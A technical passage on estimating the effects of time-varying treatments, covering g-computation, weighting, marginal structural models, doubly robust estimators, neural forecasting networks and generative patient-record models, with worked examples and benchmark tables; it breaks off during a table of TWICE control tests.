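Each regression in this version predicts only a single number, whereas forward simulation requires the joint distribution of all the changing measurements across all the intermediate steps. For 20 measurements and a horizon of 10 steps, that distribution has 180 dimensions. *G-Transformer for Conditional Average Potential Outcome Estimation over Time* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) uses this version in a neural network for this reason.

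### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting uses only the patients who followed the strategy, but counts some of them more heavily to make up for similar patients who did not. Of the 1,000 patients who started the drug, 380 continued. Severe patients had an 80% chance of continuing, so each one who continued counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. Mild patients had a 20% chance, so each one who continued counts as 1/0.2 = 5.

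| Took both courses | Patients | Weight | Weighted patients | Deaths | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 240 | 1.25 | 300 | 96 | 120 |
| Mild | 140 | 5 | 700 | 14 | 70 |
| Total | 380 | | 1,000 | 110 | 190 |

The weighted risk is 190/1,000, or 19%. Weighting has restored the severity mix of everyone who started the drug, 300 severe and 700 mild.

Among patients who took neither course, the severe patients get the larger weight. They had only a 20% chance of going without the second course, so the 120 who did count as 600. The 320 mild patients had an 80% chance and count as 400. The weighted deaths are 60 × 5 + 64 × 1.25 = 380 out of 1,000, a risk of 38%.

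The first decision needs no correction because it did not depend on the patients' history. Strictly, each weight should also include a factor of 1/0.5 = 2 for that decision, but this cancels out of the averages. The general weight is a product over all the decisions:

W = Π 1 / Pr[Aₖ | Hₖ].

Robins and colleagues call the result of this weighting a "pseudopopulation". Each patient contributes W copies to it, and treatment no longer depends on severity within it. The copying and censoring method for immortal time bias uses weights of this kind.

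Analysts rarely know the treatment probabilities and must estimate them, for instance with a logistic regression that predicts each treatment decision from the patient's history. This requires a model of how doctors prescribe, but not of how the illness develops.

Dropout from the records needs a similar adjustment. Robins and colleagues handle dropout as if it were another treatment, multiplying each weight by the inverse of the patient's probability of remaining under observation. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (Garriga, Mesinovic and colleagues, 2026) considers short courses of treatment followed by ordinary care. In that setting, the adjustment for treatment can stop when the prescribed course ends, but the adjustment for dropout has to continue until the outcome is known.

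### Marginal structural models

Weighting each strategy separately becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows, because few patients follow any one sequence of treatments. A marginal structural model pools information across strategies by assuming a simple relation between treatment and outcome. It is called "structural" because it describes potential outcomes, and "marginal" because it averages over what happens to patients after time zero.

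In the example, the risk of death is 38% with no treatment, 29% with the first course only, 28% with the second only and 19% with both. A simple model is

risk = 38% − 9.5 points × number of courses.

The model gives 28.5% for either course alone, a small error accepted for the sake of simplicity. The analyst fits it as an ordinary regression of recorded deaths on recorded treatment, weighting each patient by W. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) instead uses a logistic model with a separate coefficient for each of two decisions, so early and late treatment can have different effects.

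To predict risks for different kinds of patients, the developer adds predictors V:

logit Pr[Y(a) = 1 | V] = β₀ + β₁ × dose(a) + β₂ × V + β₃ × dose(a) × V,

where logit is the logarithm of the odds and dose(a) is the total amount of treatment under strategy a. The last term allows the benefit to vary with V. Every predictor must date from time zero or earlier. If V included severity at the second visit, the model would again hold fixed something that the first course had changed. A developer who wants fresh predictions at the second visit has to make that visit a new time zero.

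These models usually use stabilised weights, which replace the 1 in the weight's numerator with the probability of the treatment given past treatment alone:

SW = Π Pr[Aₖ | A₀, …, Aₖ₋₁] / Pr[Aₖ | Hₖ].

If the model includes predictors V, the numerator of the weight can also depend on them. In the example, 38% of patients who started the drug continued, so severe patients get a weight of 0.38/0.8 = 0.475 and mild patients get 0.38/0.2 = 1.9. The average weight is 1, and the estimated risk is still 19%.

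Robins and colleagues strongly recommend stabilised weights because the ordinary ones often vary enormously when there are many decisions. For a continuous treatment, such as a dose in milligrams, the ordinary weights make the variance infinite, so they can't be used. But stabilising doesn't improve precision if the model estimates every strategy separately, as in the example, where a mild patient still counts four times as much as a severe one. *Causal Inference* also warns against using stabilised weights for strategies that respond to the patient's condition.

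A marginal structural model cannot show how a treatment's effect depends on severity at later visits. Robins developed another method, g-estimation, that can. In the example, the analyst would first estimate that the second course lowers the risk by 10 points, then remove that benefit from the records. Among the 1,000 patients who started the drug, 252 died and 380 took the second course, so without it about 252 + 38 = 290 would have died. Among the 1,000 who did not start, about 324 + 56 = 380 would have died. The difference, 9 points, is the effect of the first course. G-estimation is less common for survival times. *Using generalized linear models to implement g-estimation for survival data* (Seaman, Keogh and colleagues, 2021) reports that flexible versions for such data were lacking until recently.

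### Doubly robust estimators

G-computation relies on a model of outcomes, and weighting relies on a model of treatment decisions. A doubly robust estimator combines them and gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. For patients who started the drug in the example, it is the average of

prediction + weight × (outcome − prediction),

where the weight is zero for those who did not continue.

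Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts a 28.9% risk of death for everyone who takes both courses. It then predicts 289 deaths among 1,000 patients, whereas the weighted records contain 190. The second term subtracts the difference of 99 deaths, which leaves a risk of 19%.

If the outcome model is right but the treatment model ignores severity, every patient who continued gets the same weight, 1/0.38. The outcome model predicts 96 deaths among the 240 severe patients and 14 among the 140 mild ones, the same numbers as were recorded, so there is nothing to correct and the estimate is again 19%. If both models ignore severity, the estimate is 28.9%, the same as in the unadjusted comparison.

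With several decisions, the estimator applies a correction at each one:

Q₀ + Σ Wₖ × (Qₖ₊₁ − Qₖ),

where the sum runs from k = 0 to K and Q is the series of regressions described above. Wₖ is the weight up to decision k for patients still following the strategy, and zero for the rest. Averaging this quantity over all patients gives the average outcome under the strategy. To make predictions for particular patients, developers can use it as the outcome in a further regression on the predictors.

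*Causal Inference* credits Bang and Robins (2005) with a version that builds the weights into the regressions. It also works if the treatment models are right for the earlier decisions and the outcome models are right for the later ones. Garriga and colleagues extend the approach to survival with dropout, on the stricter condition that either all the outcome regressions are correct or the treatment and dropout models both are. In their method, small errors in the two sets of models affect the result mainly through the product of those errors, so errors of 10% in each would leave an error of roughly 1%. This makes it easier to use flexible machine-learning models, whose estimates improve slowly as data are added and are rarely exactly right.

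### Why the difficulty starts at two steps

At the second visit, only one treatment decision remains before the outcome, and the doctor already knows how severe the illness is. A model that predicts death from the recorded history and the chosen treatment would correctly estimate the risk as 40% and 50% for severe patients, and 10% and 20% for mild ones. Hess and colleagues note that time-varying confounding does not arise for predictions one step ahead, because adjusting for the recorded history is enough.

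A prediction made at the first visit depends on two treatment decisions, and nobody yet knows the severity that will influence the second. A neural network trained to predict death from the history at that visit and both treatments will give a risk of 28.9% for patients who take both courses and 28.2% for those who take neither.

The steps here are the treatment decisions that the strategy fixes, and their number may have little to do with calendar time. A prediction of survival five years after an operation involves one decision if later care is left to doctors' usual habits, while a two-day prediction in intensive care may involve dozens. In the example, 25.2% of those who took the first course died, compared with 32.4% of those who skipped it. These are the correct risks for taking or skipping the first course and then receiving ordinary care. The benefit is only 7.2 points because doctors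 gave the second course to 56% of those who had skipped the first and 38% of those who had taken it.

### How each method fails

Weighting tends to fail when few patients follow the strategy. In the example, the 380 patients who took both courses provide about as much information as 258 equally weighted patients. If the same prescribing pattern continued for ten visits, a patient treated every time would have a weight of about 9 if severe at every visit, but nearly 10 million if mild at every visit. The outcome of one such mild patient could determine the whole estimate. Analysts can cap the largest weights, but this brings back some of the confounding. In the example, a cap of 2.5 would change the estimate from 19% to 23.8%.

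*Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (2019) describes weighting as easier to carry out than the g-formula, but warns that the estimates may be imprecise when analysts cannot pool strategies in a marginal structural model, as is often the case for strategies that respond to the patient's condition. Precision also depends on how closely a strategy resembles ordinary practice. Of the 1,000 patients who started the drug, 800 fit the rule of continuing only in severe cases, and each has a weight of 1.25.

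If some kinds of patients never receive a treatment, weighting can give a badly wrong estimate even when no weight is large. Suppose no mild patient had taken the second course. The 240 severe patients would still have weights of 1.25, and the estimated risk would be 40%. Their weights would add up to 300 instead of 1,000, which is the warning sign. Robins and colleagues advise against marginal structural models in studies of workplace exposure, the setting of Robins's original 1986 application, because people who are off work are never exposed.

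G-computation would extrapolate to the missing mild patients. A regression might assume that the second course lowers their risk by 10 points, as it does for severe patients. The result would be right here only because the invented numbers happen to fit that assumption, and the confidence interval could be narrow even though the result depends on it.

Even with plentiful data, g-computation needs good models of how the illness develops. If the model predicted that 40% of treated patients would become severely ill, when the true figure is 30%, the estimated risk with both courses would be 22% instead of 19%. In a longer simulation, each wrongly predicted state becomes an input to the next prediction, so errors can build up. *Causal Inference* describes a related problem called the g-null paradox. When a treatment changes the confounders but has no effect on the outcome, the standard models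 used in g-computation generally cannot all be correct, and with enough data they may indicate an effect. According to the book, this bias is usually small compared with random variation.

Fitting regressions backwards from the last decision to the first avoids simulating the illness, but errors in each regression carry into the next. The regression for the last decision also has the fewest patients still following the strategy. If half of them left it at each of ten decisions, only about one in 1,000 would remain for that regression.

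Errors also accumulate in the weights. If a model underestimates frail patients' chance of treatment by a tenth at each of ten decisions, the frail patients who were always treated get weights almost three times too large. Mistakes in recorded treatment can have a similar effect, because every method must adjust for a history that includes past treatment. For example, a database may show that a patient was prescribed tablets but not whether she took them.

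Analysts can check their models by estimating the same risk with both g-computation and weighting. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of the models is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the models are right, since both may be biased in the same direction. In the two-step example, the methods had to agree because they are algebraically equivalent when applied to simple counts. They would have given the same wrong answer if doctors had also acted on something missing from the records.

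## Choosing among neural networks that forecast treatment response

In the two-visit example of the previous section, the doctor's second decision depended only on whether the illness had become severe. An intensive care record can contain 25 vital signs for every hour of a stay, and a doctor may respond both to their latest values and to how they have changed over the past day. Researchers have therefore built g-computation, weighting and other adjustments into neural networks, which can process a long history without anyone specifying in advance which patterns matter.

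The networks have much the same inputs and target. The inputs are the patient's history up to time t, written Hₜ, and a planned sequence of treatments. The history contains past measurements, past treatments and fixed traits such as sex. The target is

E[Yₜ₊τ(aₜ, …, aₜ₊τ₋₁) | Hₜ],

the average outcome τ steps later if everyone with that history followed the plan. Most designs use one of two architectures. A recurrent network reads the record one time step at a time and carries a memory forward; the usual kind is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. A transformer compares all the time steps with one another at once. The training objective matters more than the architecture for our purposes, because it determines whether and how the network adjusts for confounding.

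### Learned weights and simulated patients

Lim, Alaa and van der Schaar introduced the recurrent marginal structural network in 2018. Bica, Jordon and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations*, describe it as a marginal structural model with recurrent networks in place of regressions. Some of these networks estimate the probability of each treatment given the history, which yields a weight for every patient. Another network then learns to forecast outcomes by minimising the weighted squared error,

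Σ weight × (recorded outcome − forecast)².

The design needs extra networks just for the weights, and it does nothing about weights that become extreme over many decisions.

G-Net, from 2021, is a neural version of g-computation. It learns to predict a patient's next measurements from the history and the latest treatment, then simulates many courses of the illness under a given treatment plan and averages the outcomes. The plan can also be a rule that chooses each treatment based on the simulated measurements. Xiong and colleagues published a transformer version in 2024.

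### Representations that hide the treatment

Bica and colleagues wanted to avoid weights. They reasoned that a network could break the link between history and treatment by summarising each history as a list of numbers that could not be used to predict the next treatment. This list is called a balanced representation.

Their counterfactual recurrent network has an encoder, which reads the history and produces the representation, and two small networks that read the representation. One predicts the next outcome and the other tries to guess the treatment. The guesser trains to be as accurate as possible, while the encoder trains to minimise

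outcome error − λ × guessing error.

Training therefore rewards the encoder whenever the guesser does badly, and the developer sets λ to choose how much predictive accuracy to give up for balance. To forecast several steps ahead, a second recurrent network, the decoder, starts from the representation and takes the planned treatments one at a time, using each predicted outcome as an input to the next prediction.

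The Causal Transformer (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2022) replaces the recurrent network with three linked transformers, one each for measurements, treatments and outcomes. It also uses a slightly different balancing objective, which trains the encoder to push the treatment classifier towards giving every treatment the same probability, rather than to maximise the classifier's error.

### Iterated regressions in one network

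In *IGC-Net for Conditional Average Potential Outcome Estimation Over Time*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2024) built a network around the version of g-computation that works backwards through regressions. They first called it the G-transformer, then renamed it IGC-Net, for "iterative G-computation network". The later version of their paper uses "G-transformer" for Xiong and colleagues' network, so the name can refer to either network depending on the paper.

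IGC-Net has one output for each decision in the plan, and each output fits one of the regressions. In the two-visit example, the second output would learn to estimate the risk of death from the history at the second visit, and the first would learn to predict that estimate from the history at the first visit.

A statistician would finish the last regression before starting the one before it. IGC-Net trains all of them together, by alternating between two steps. It generates the predictions that serve as targets for the earlier outputs, then adjusts the whole network to reduce

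Σ (Qₖ − Qₖ₊₁)²,

where Qₖ is the output for decision k and the final target is the recorded outcome. The early targets are poor, because the outputs that generate them have barely begun to learn. They improve as training goes on, starting with the last output, whose target is always real data.

This design needs neither weights nor simulated measurements. However, the published training procedure takes one fixed treatment sequence as an input, so a developer who wants to compare five plans would have to train the network five times.

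### Two objections to balancing

Hess and colleagues argue that the counterfactual recurrent network and the Causal Transformer estimate the wrong quantity whenever the horizon is two steps or more. According to them, these networks estimate

E[Yₜ₊τ | Hₜ, Aₜ = aₜ, …, Aₜ₊τ₋₁ = aₜ₊τ₋₁],

the average outcome among patients who happened to follow the plan. In the two-visit example, this is 28.9% for taking both courses, whereas the correct figure is 19%. Balancing the first-visit history would not help, because the first treatment was already unrelated to it. The bias comes from the second decision, and more data would not remove it. The critics here include all three developers of the Causal Transformer.

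When the recurrent network's decoder feeds predicted outcomes back in, it performs a crude form of g-computation for one confounder, the outcome itself. If tumour size is both the outcome and what guides the next dose, the decoder carries forward an estimate of it, although only a single value instead of the range of sizes that might arise. It does not carry forward other measurements, so if doctors in intensive care adjust a blood pressure drug according to lactate, a sign of poor circulation, the decoder has no lactate values after the first step.

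The other objection applies even to a single decision. Suppose a network must predict, at the second visit, what a further course would do for the 1,000 patients who started the drug. Severity strongly predicts treatment, since 63% of those who continued were severely ill, against 10% of those who stopped, so a perfectly balanced representation cannot contain it. A network without that information predicts a 28.9% risk of death with the second course and 22.9% without the course. Balancing has therefore brought back confounding by indication, making a drug that lowers every patient's risk by 10 percentage points appear to raise it by 6. Real networks are not perfectly balanced, so they keep some information about severity, but how much depends on λ and on how training goes.

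### The case for balancing

Balancing is better justified as a way to cope with limited data. If only a few mildly ill patients took the drug, a flexible network can learn almost any pattern for them because few recorded outcomes constrain it. Making the representation similar in treated and untreated patients discourages the network from relying on features that appear in only one group. Hess and colleagues accept that researchers originally designed balancing to reduce this kind of random error, but object to using it to correct for confounding.

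Nguyen, Robles-Granda and Varshney (2026), in *CAETC*, derive a formal version of this argument for a choice between two treatments:

error under the recorded treatment + error under the other treatment ≤ error in treated patients + error in untreated patients + W × √D.

Here D measures how much the representation differs between treated and untreated patients, and W is a constant that depends on the largest possible error. Nobody can measure the error under the treatment a patient did not receive, but the bound limits it. If D is small, a network that predicts recorded outcomes well in both groups must also predict the unrecorded ones fairly well.

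The theorem requires an invertible representation, meaning one from which the full history can be recovered. This condition prevents the loss of information about severity in the example above, but it also undercuts the argument for balancing. An invertible representation predicts treatment as well as the history itself does, so D cannot shrink. It therefore cannot be fully balanced unless treatment was unrelated to history. The theorem also covers only the next outcome, so it does not answer the objection about longer horizons.

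Nguyen and colleagues propose a compromise called CAETC. It balances the representation but must also reconstruct the current measurements, outcome and treatment from it, which penalises the network for discarding them. Earlier designs add the planned treatment to the list of inputs, where it can have little influence among hundreds of other numbers. CAETC instead learns a separate transformation for each treatment, which rescales and shifts every number in the representation before the network predicts the next outcome.

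### What happened when researchers removed balancing

In *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series*, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024) tested balancing by training the counterfactual recurrent network and the Causal Transformer with and without their balancing objectives. They compared both versions with older methods. The main test used a simulator of tumour growth under chemotherapy and radiotherapy, in which the true outcome of every treatment plan is known. One of the simulator's settings controls the strength of confounding, meaning how closely treatment follows the patient's recorded state.

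The table shows the root-mean-square error of predictions five steps ahead, averaged over five runs. This error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true outcomes, so lower is better.

| Method | Strength 1 | Strength 3 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Transformer | 0.83 | 1.04 | 7.49 |
| The same without balancing | 0.81 | 0.97 | 5.08 |
| Counterfactual recurrent network | 0.82 | 1.69 | 7.33 |
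| The same without balancing | 0.79 | 0.96 | 7.73 |
| Recurrent marginal structural network | 1.11 | 1.33 | 5.13 |
| G-Net | 1.26 | 1.31 | 5.47 |
| Linear marginal structural model | 2.31 | 2.92 | 4.62 |

At strength 1, balancing made almost no difference. At strength 3, removing it cut the recurrent network's error by more than 40%. At strength 10, removing it made the Causal Transformer much more accurate but the recurrent network slightly less accurate at horizons of three to five steps. Neither difference at strength 10 is reliable because results varied so much between runs. The Causal Transformer's standard deviation was 2.8 with balancing and 1.7 without.

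A linear marginal structural model was the worst method under weak confounding, but at confounding strength 10 (last row) it had the lowest error at every horizon from two to five steps.

Balancing ought to be most useful when doctors' habits change after training. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained the networks at strength 10 and tested them at strength 1. For forecasts five steps ahead, the Causal Transformer's error was 3.60 with balancing and 1.26 without, and the recurrent network's was 2.13 with balancing and 1.63 without. Balancing also did not help when the networks could use only a short stretch of history, or when the researchers replaced the tumours with simulated outcomes for real intensive care patients.

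To find out why, they trained another network to reconstruct the original measurements from the Causal Transformer's representations. At strength 10, its reconstructions improved increasingly without balancing, but with balancing its error never settled. This fits the objection that balancing discards information about confounders. In plots of the representations, the treatment groups overlapped about as much with balancing as without it, which suggests that balancing had done little to make the groups more alike.

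These results are evidence against balancing, but they do not show that a network without it forecasts correctly. Neither version properly adjusts for later treatment decisions, so both can be biased when forecasting two or more steps ahead.

In *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result while testing CLEF, a method that predicts a future measurement by multiplying its latest value by a factor learned from the history, the treatment and the time gap. They added CLEF to the same two networks and tried each with gradient reversal (the recurrent network's balancing method), with the Causal Transformer's method and with no balancing. The versions without balancing were the best on both simulated tumours and simulated intensive care outcomes.

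Li and colleagues conclude that the learned factors produce balance by themselves, because treatment was at least as hard to predict from CLEF's representations as from those of the same networks without CLEF. But this comparison does not separate networks with a balancing objective from those without one, so it cannot show why dropping the objective helped. The loss of information that Huang and colleagues found would explain the improvement equally well.

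The best recent evidence in favour of balancing comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who removed it from CAETC. In a tumour simulation with confounding strength 8, the average error over five steps rose from 8.89 to 9.43. Results varied more than this between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.6 to 1.6 at individual horizons. In the same study, neither the counterfactual recurrent network nor the Causal Transformer outperformed a plain LSTM in the tumour simulation. Balancing may therefore help a network that must also preserve its inputs, but the benefit was small.

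### Why a biased network can beat an unbiased one

Hess and colleagues compared the main designs on the same tumour model and on semi-synthetic data that combined 25 vital signs from real intensive care patients with simulated treatments and outcomes. The table shows average errors over five runs. For the intensive care data, the networks were trained on 1,000 patients.

| Network | Tumours, strength 10, 2 steps | Tumours, strength 20, 2 steps | Intensive care, 2 steps | Intensive care, 6 steps |
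|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual recurrent network | 4.05 | 4.80 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Causal Transformer | 3.44 | 4.49 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Recurrent marginal structural network | 3.34 | 4.62 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| G-Net | 3.51 | 4.24 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| G-transformer of Xiong and colleagues | 5.42 | 6.00 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| IGC-Net | 3.13 | 3.71 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

On the tumour data, IGC-Net had the lowest error, and its lead over the balanced networks grew with confounding, as the theory predicts. More surprisingly, on the intensive care data the Causal Transformer beat G-Net, the weighted network and Xiong and colleagues' G-transformer, even though they adjust properly for confounding and it does not.

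A method's forecasts can be wrong because they are off on average (bias) or because they vary with the particular patients it learned from (variance). The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Suppose one method has a bias of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while another has no bias and a standard deviation of 0.8. Their root-mean-square errors are 0.5 and 0.8, so the biased method is more accurate. With four times as many patients, both standard deviations would typically halve. The errors would then be 0.43 and 0.40, making the unbiased method slightly more accurate.

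For a forecast six steps ahead, G-Net has to model 25 vital signs over five intermediate steps, and the weighted network has to divide by a product of six probabilities. The Causal Transformer does neither, so its forecasts are steadier. The simulated tumours have no changing measurements apart from their size, which makes forecasting much easier for G-Net.

Variance is probably not the whole explanation. When Hess and colleagues tripled the number of intensive care patients to 3,000, G-Net's error six steps ahead rose from 1.03 to 1.11, and the Causal Transformer's stayed at about 0.6. G-Net may simply have been a poor model of how vital signs change. It also did badly at an easier task, predicting the diastolic blood pressure of real patients under the treatment they received. With 3,000 patients and a horizon of two steps, its error was 11.9, against 9.1 for both the Causal Transformer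 and IGC-Net.

The most informative result comes from an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system at a time. Hess and colleagues kept IGC-Net's transformer but trained it directly on recorded outcomes, without the iterated regressions, and it performed clearly worse. Because the two versions shared an architecture, this difference is better evidence for the adjustment than a comparison between networks that differ in many ways. Hess and colleagues also varied how predictable treatment was from the patient's state. IGC-Net, the Causal Transformer and the weighted network had nearly equal errors of 2.5 to 2.6 when the treatment groups overlapped well, but errors of 3.9, 4.3 and 4.4 respectively when overlap was poor.

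Error figures should not be compared between studies. For the Causal Transformer at confounding strength 10 and two steps ahead, Hess and colleagues reported an error of 3.44 and Huang and colleagues reported 6.72, although both used the same basic tumour model.

### DeepBlip and later comparisons

The designs so far predict an outcome under each plan and leave the user to subtract one from another. Ma, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2025), in *DeepBlip*, estimate the difference directly, with a neural version of g-estimation. A "blip" is the effect of one treatment decision, given everything that came before it. For two plans a and b, DeepBlip predicts the difference in outcome as

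Σ ψₖ(Hₜ) × (aₖ − bₖ),

where ψₖ is the effect of treatment at decision k for a patient with history Hₜ. In the two-visit example, the effects of −9 and −10 percentage points add up to the correct total of −19.

Training has two stages. First, one network predicts the outcome and the treatments from the patient's history at each decision. Subtracting these predictions from the recorded values leaves the part of each treatment and of the outcome that the history does not explain. A second network then learns the treatment effects that best relate these two remainders. Small errors in the first stage have little influence on the estimated effects, for much the same reason as with the doubly robust estimators in the previous section.

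Earlier methods of this kind had to train a separate model for each decision, working from the last to the first. DeepBlip learns all the effects at once, so its training time barely grows with the horizon. Because the effects do not depend on the plan, one pass through the network is enough to compare any number of treatment sequences.

This convenience depends on a strong simplification. In the main version, the effects of separate treatments add up, so a second dose has the same effect whether or not the patient had the first. Ma and colleagues note that developers can add terms for interactions between treatments. The formula also compares only fixed treatment sequences, not rules that adjust treatment to the patient's later condition.

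Ma and colleagues tested DeepBlip on semi-synthetic intensive care data at longer horizons. They use the name "G-transformer" for the network by Hess and colleagues, which is listed here as IGC-Net. The errors are for the difference between two treatment plans, on a normalised scale.

| Method | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no adjustment | 0.89 | 1.42 | 3.11 |
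| Recurrent marginal structural network | 0.98 | 1.65 | 3.55 |
| Counterfactual recurrent network | 0.66 | 1.22 | 2.04 |
| Causal Transformer | 0.64 | 1.18 | 1.98 |
| G-Net | 0.58 | 1.38 | 3.12 |
| IGC-Net | 0.52 | 0.85 | 1.50 |
| DeepBlip | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

DeepBlip and IGC-Net performed almost equally at three steps, but DeepBlip did better at longer horizons. G-Net beat the balanced networks at three steps but did much worse than them at ten, as one would expect if its simulation errors build up. The balanced networks did better than the plain one in this test, but the plain network had a separate design, so the test does not isolate the effect of balancing, whereas Huang and colleagues' comparison did.

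In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published another comparison on semi-synthetic intensive care data, with 2,000 training patients and horizons of up to ten steps. CAETC had the lowest average error, 0.535 when built on an LSTM. A plain LSTM came close at 0.554, ahead of the counterfactual recurrent network (0.578), the weighted network (0.654) and the Causal Transformer (0.684). The Causal Transformer's error rose sharply with the horizon. It was lower than the plain LSTM's one step ahead (0.324 against 0.363) but the highest of all the networks at ten steps. The comparison did not include G-Net, IGC-Net or DeepBlip, so it does not show whether CAETC is as accurate as networks that adjust for later decisions.

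Other researchers have tried to find better representations. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) describes COSTAR, which learns from unlabelled histories to improve its representations before it predicts outcomes. *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026) compares a further method with baselines that include the two balanced networks and ACTIN, which also removes treatment information from its representations. Beating these three baselines does not show that a new method is better than one that adjusts by iterated regression.

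### Matching the network to the decision

If only one treatment decision remains before the outcome, a plain network that predicts recorded outcomes from the patient's history and treatment is a sensible starting point. The experiments give little reason to add balancing by default.

When there are two or more treatment decisions, the developer needs a method that adjusts for the later ones. IGC-Net suits a short list of fixed plans, such as "start now and continue" against "never start". DeepBlip suits a search through many fixed sequences, especially at long horizons, if the effects of separate treatments can reasonably be added. It estimates only differences, so a doctor who also wants to tell a patient her risk under each plan will need another model for the baseline. Simulation in the style of G-Net suits rules that respond to the patient's condition, although the results above suggest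 keeping the number of simulated measurements small. Weighting is easiest to defend when there are few decisions and doctors often made each of the available choices.

Whatever the design, a developer should also train the same network with its adjustment switched off, along with a linear marginal structural model. If both do at least as well as the full network on simulated data that resemble the intended patients, the added complexity is not justified. Training the network several times is just as important, because with standard deviations as large as those at strength 10, two copies of the same network could recommend different treatments for the same patient.

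Published rankings give only limited help in choosing among these networks, because IGC-Net, DeepBlip and CAETC each came first overall in the study that introduced it. The DeepBlip study also tested IGC-Net, but it shares two authors with the IGC-Net paper.

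## Testing what-if forecasts from generative models of patient records

The networks in the previous section predict a chosen outcome under a planned treatment. A generative model of patient records instead learns to continue the record. Developers turn each record into a sequence of tokens, such as "potassium result", "top tenth of values", "15 to 30 minutes pass" and "insulin ordered". They then train a transformer to predict each token from the ones before it. Given a new patient's record, the model can generate a possible future one token at a time, much as a language model generates text.

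The model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so repeated runs produce different futures. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) explains that if 60 of 100 simulated futures include a hospital readmission, the estimated risk of readmission is 60%. Researchers can use the same futures to answer many other questions, because nobody has to choose an outcome before training. This flexibility is one reason researchers see such models as a route to digital twins.

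### Writing a treatment into the record

A researcher can forecast a drug's effect by adding an order for it to a patient's record, sampling possible futures from the model, and comparing them with futures sampled without the order. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, did this for intensive care patients. When a patient's potassium result was dangerously high, they cut the record at that result and sampled 50 futures for each option. In the insulin arm, they inserted an insulin order 63 minutes later, the typical delay in real care, and then let the model continue the record for the few hours in which they counted outcomes. In the control arm, they banned insulin and the other drugs under test, and redrew the token whenever the model produced one. Both arms used the same random numbers, so they were identical until the insulin order.

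This is g-computation by simulation. The model generates the patient states that would follow, and counting outcomes across the simulated futures averages over those states. The model also generates later treatments, so the strategy in the insulin arm is "order insulin now, then give usual care".

As with any g-computation, the result is a treatment effect only if the record contains the reasons for each order. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Doctors start it when a patient's pressure is low and not recovering, so an order for it is a sign that the pressure may stay low.

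Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records and the same low reading. Half are having a brief dip, and the other half are deteriorating. Doctors can usually tell the two groups apart at the bedside, but they do not record the difference.

| Patients | Vasopressor | Recovered within an hour | No vasopressor | Recovered within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief dip | 50 | 48 (96%) | 450 | 405 (90%) |
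| Deteriorating | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All | 450 | 248 (55%) | 550 | 435 (79%) |

Giving everyone the drug would raise the recovery rate from 60% to 73%. A generative model cannot distinguish the two groups, so it learns that 55% of patients recover after an order for the drug and 79% recover without one. Adding the order to a patient's record therefore lowers the predicted recovery rate by 24 percentage points. More accurate forecasting would not fix this, because 55% is the actual recovery rate among patients whose records contain the order.

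*EHR-MPC* (Pickard, Qi and colleagues, 2026) already uses such simulations to plan treatment for sepsis. It simulates several treatments for a patient, chooses the one with the best simulated outcome, and repeats the process as new data arrive. Such a planner is especially vulnerable to confounding because it will tend to pick treatments that confounding makes look better than they are. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) deliberately leaves out simulations of medication choices, citing unresolved methodological problems and the lack of an accepted way to evaluate the results. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) warns that a difference between two simulated futures may reflect how doctors select patients for treatment.

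A generative model can also support a conventional analysis. *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to summarise patients' histories and adjust for confounding, without simulating treatments.

### How well TWICE forecasts

Lyu and colleagues trained TWICE, a transformer with 79 million parameters, on the intensive care records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They tested it on 8,995 stays by other patients. Twenty-four hours into each stay, the model predicted up to 19 yes-or-no outcomes, most of them for the next day, such as whether the patient would need a ventilator.

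For comparison, they trained 144 configurations of conventional models directly on these outcomes and used data from separate patients to select the best one. TWICE had a mean AUROC (the c-statistic) of 0.836, compared with 0.834 for the best conventional model, a difference that chance could easily explain. TWICE was better at predicting new ventilation and worse at predicting death. Its probabilities were less well calibrated, with an average gap between predicted and observed risk of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the conventional model.

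Without retraining, TWICE performed about as well as the same conventional model on records from another Boston hospital and better on a sample from 133 hospitals across the United States (0.763 against 0.734). These are strong results by the usual standards for a prediction model.

### Side effects, inert drugs and opposite treatments

Lyu and colleagues then tested the what-if forecasts using treatments with known effects as controls. They fixed the outcomes and expected directions beforehand, and an effect passed only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely on the expected side of zero.

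One group of controls used known side effects, which are less prone to confounding by indication because doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects. Another used pantoprazole, a stomach-protecting drug that should not change potassium, glucose, blood pressure, oxygen or heart rate within hours. The most demanding controls used opposite treatments, which should worsen an abnormal measurement, such as potassium chloride for a patient whose potassium is already too high.

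| Order written into the record | Outcome | Expected change | Change in predicted probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, at high potassium | Glucose below 70 mg/dL within 6 hours | Up | +3.1 |
| Dexmedetomidine, at start of ventilation | Heart rate below 50 within 6 hours | Up | +3.3 |
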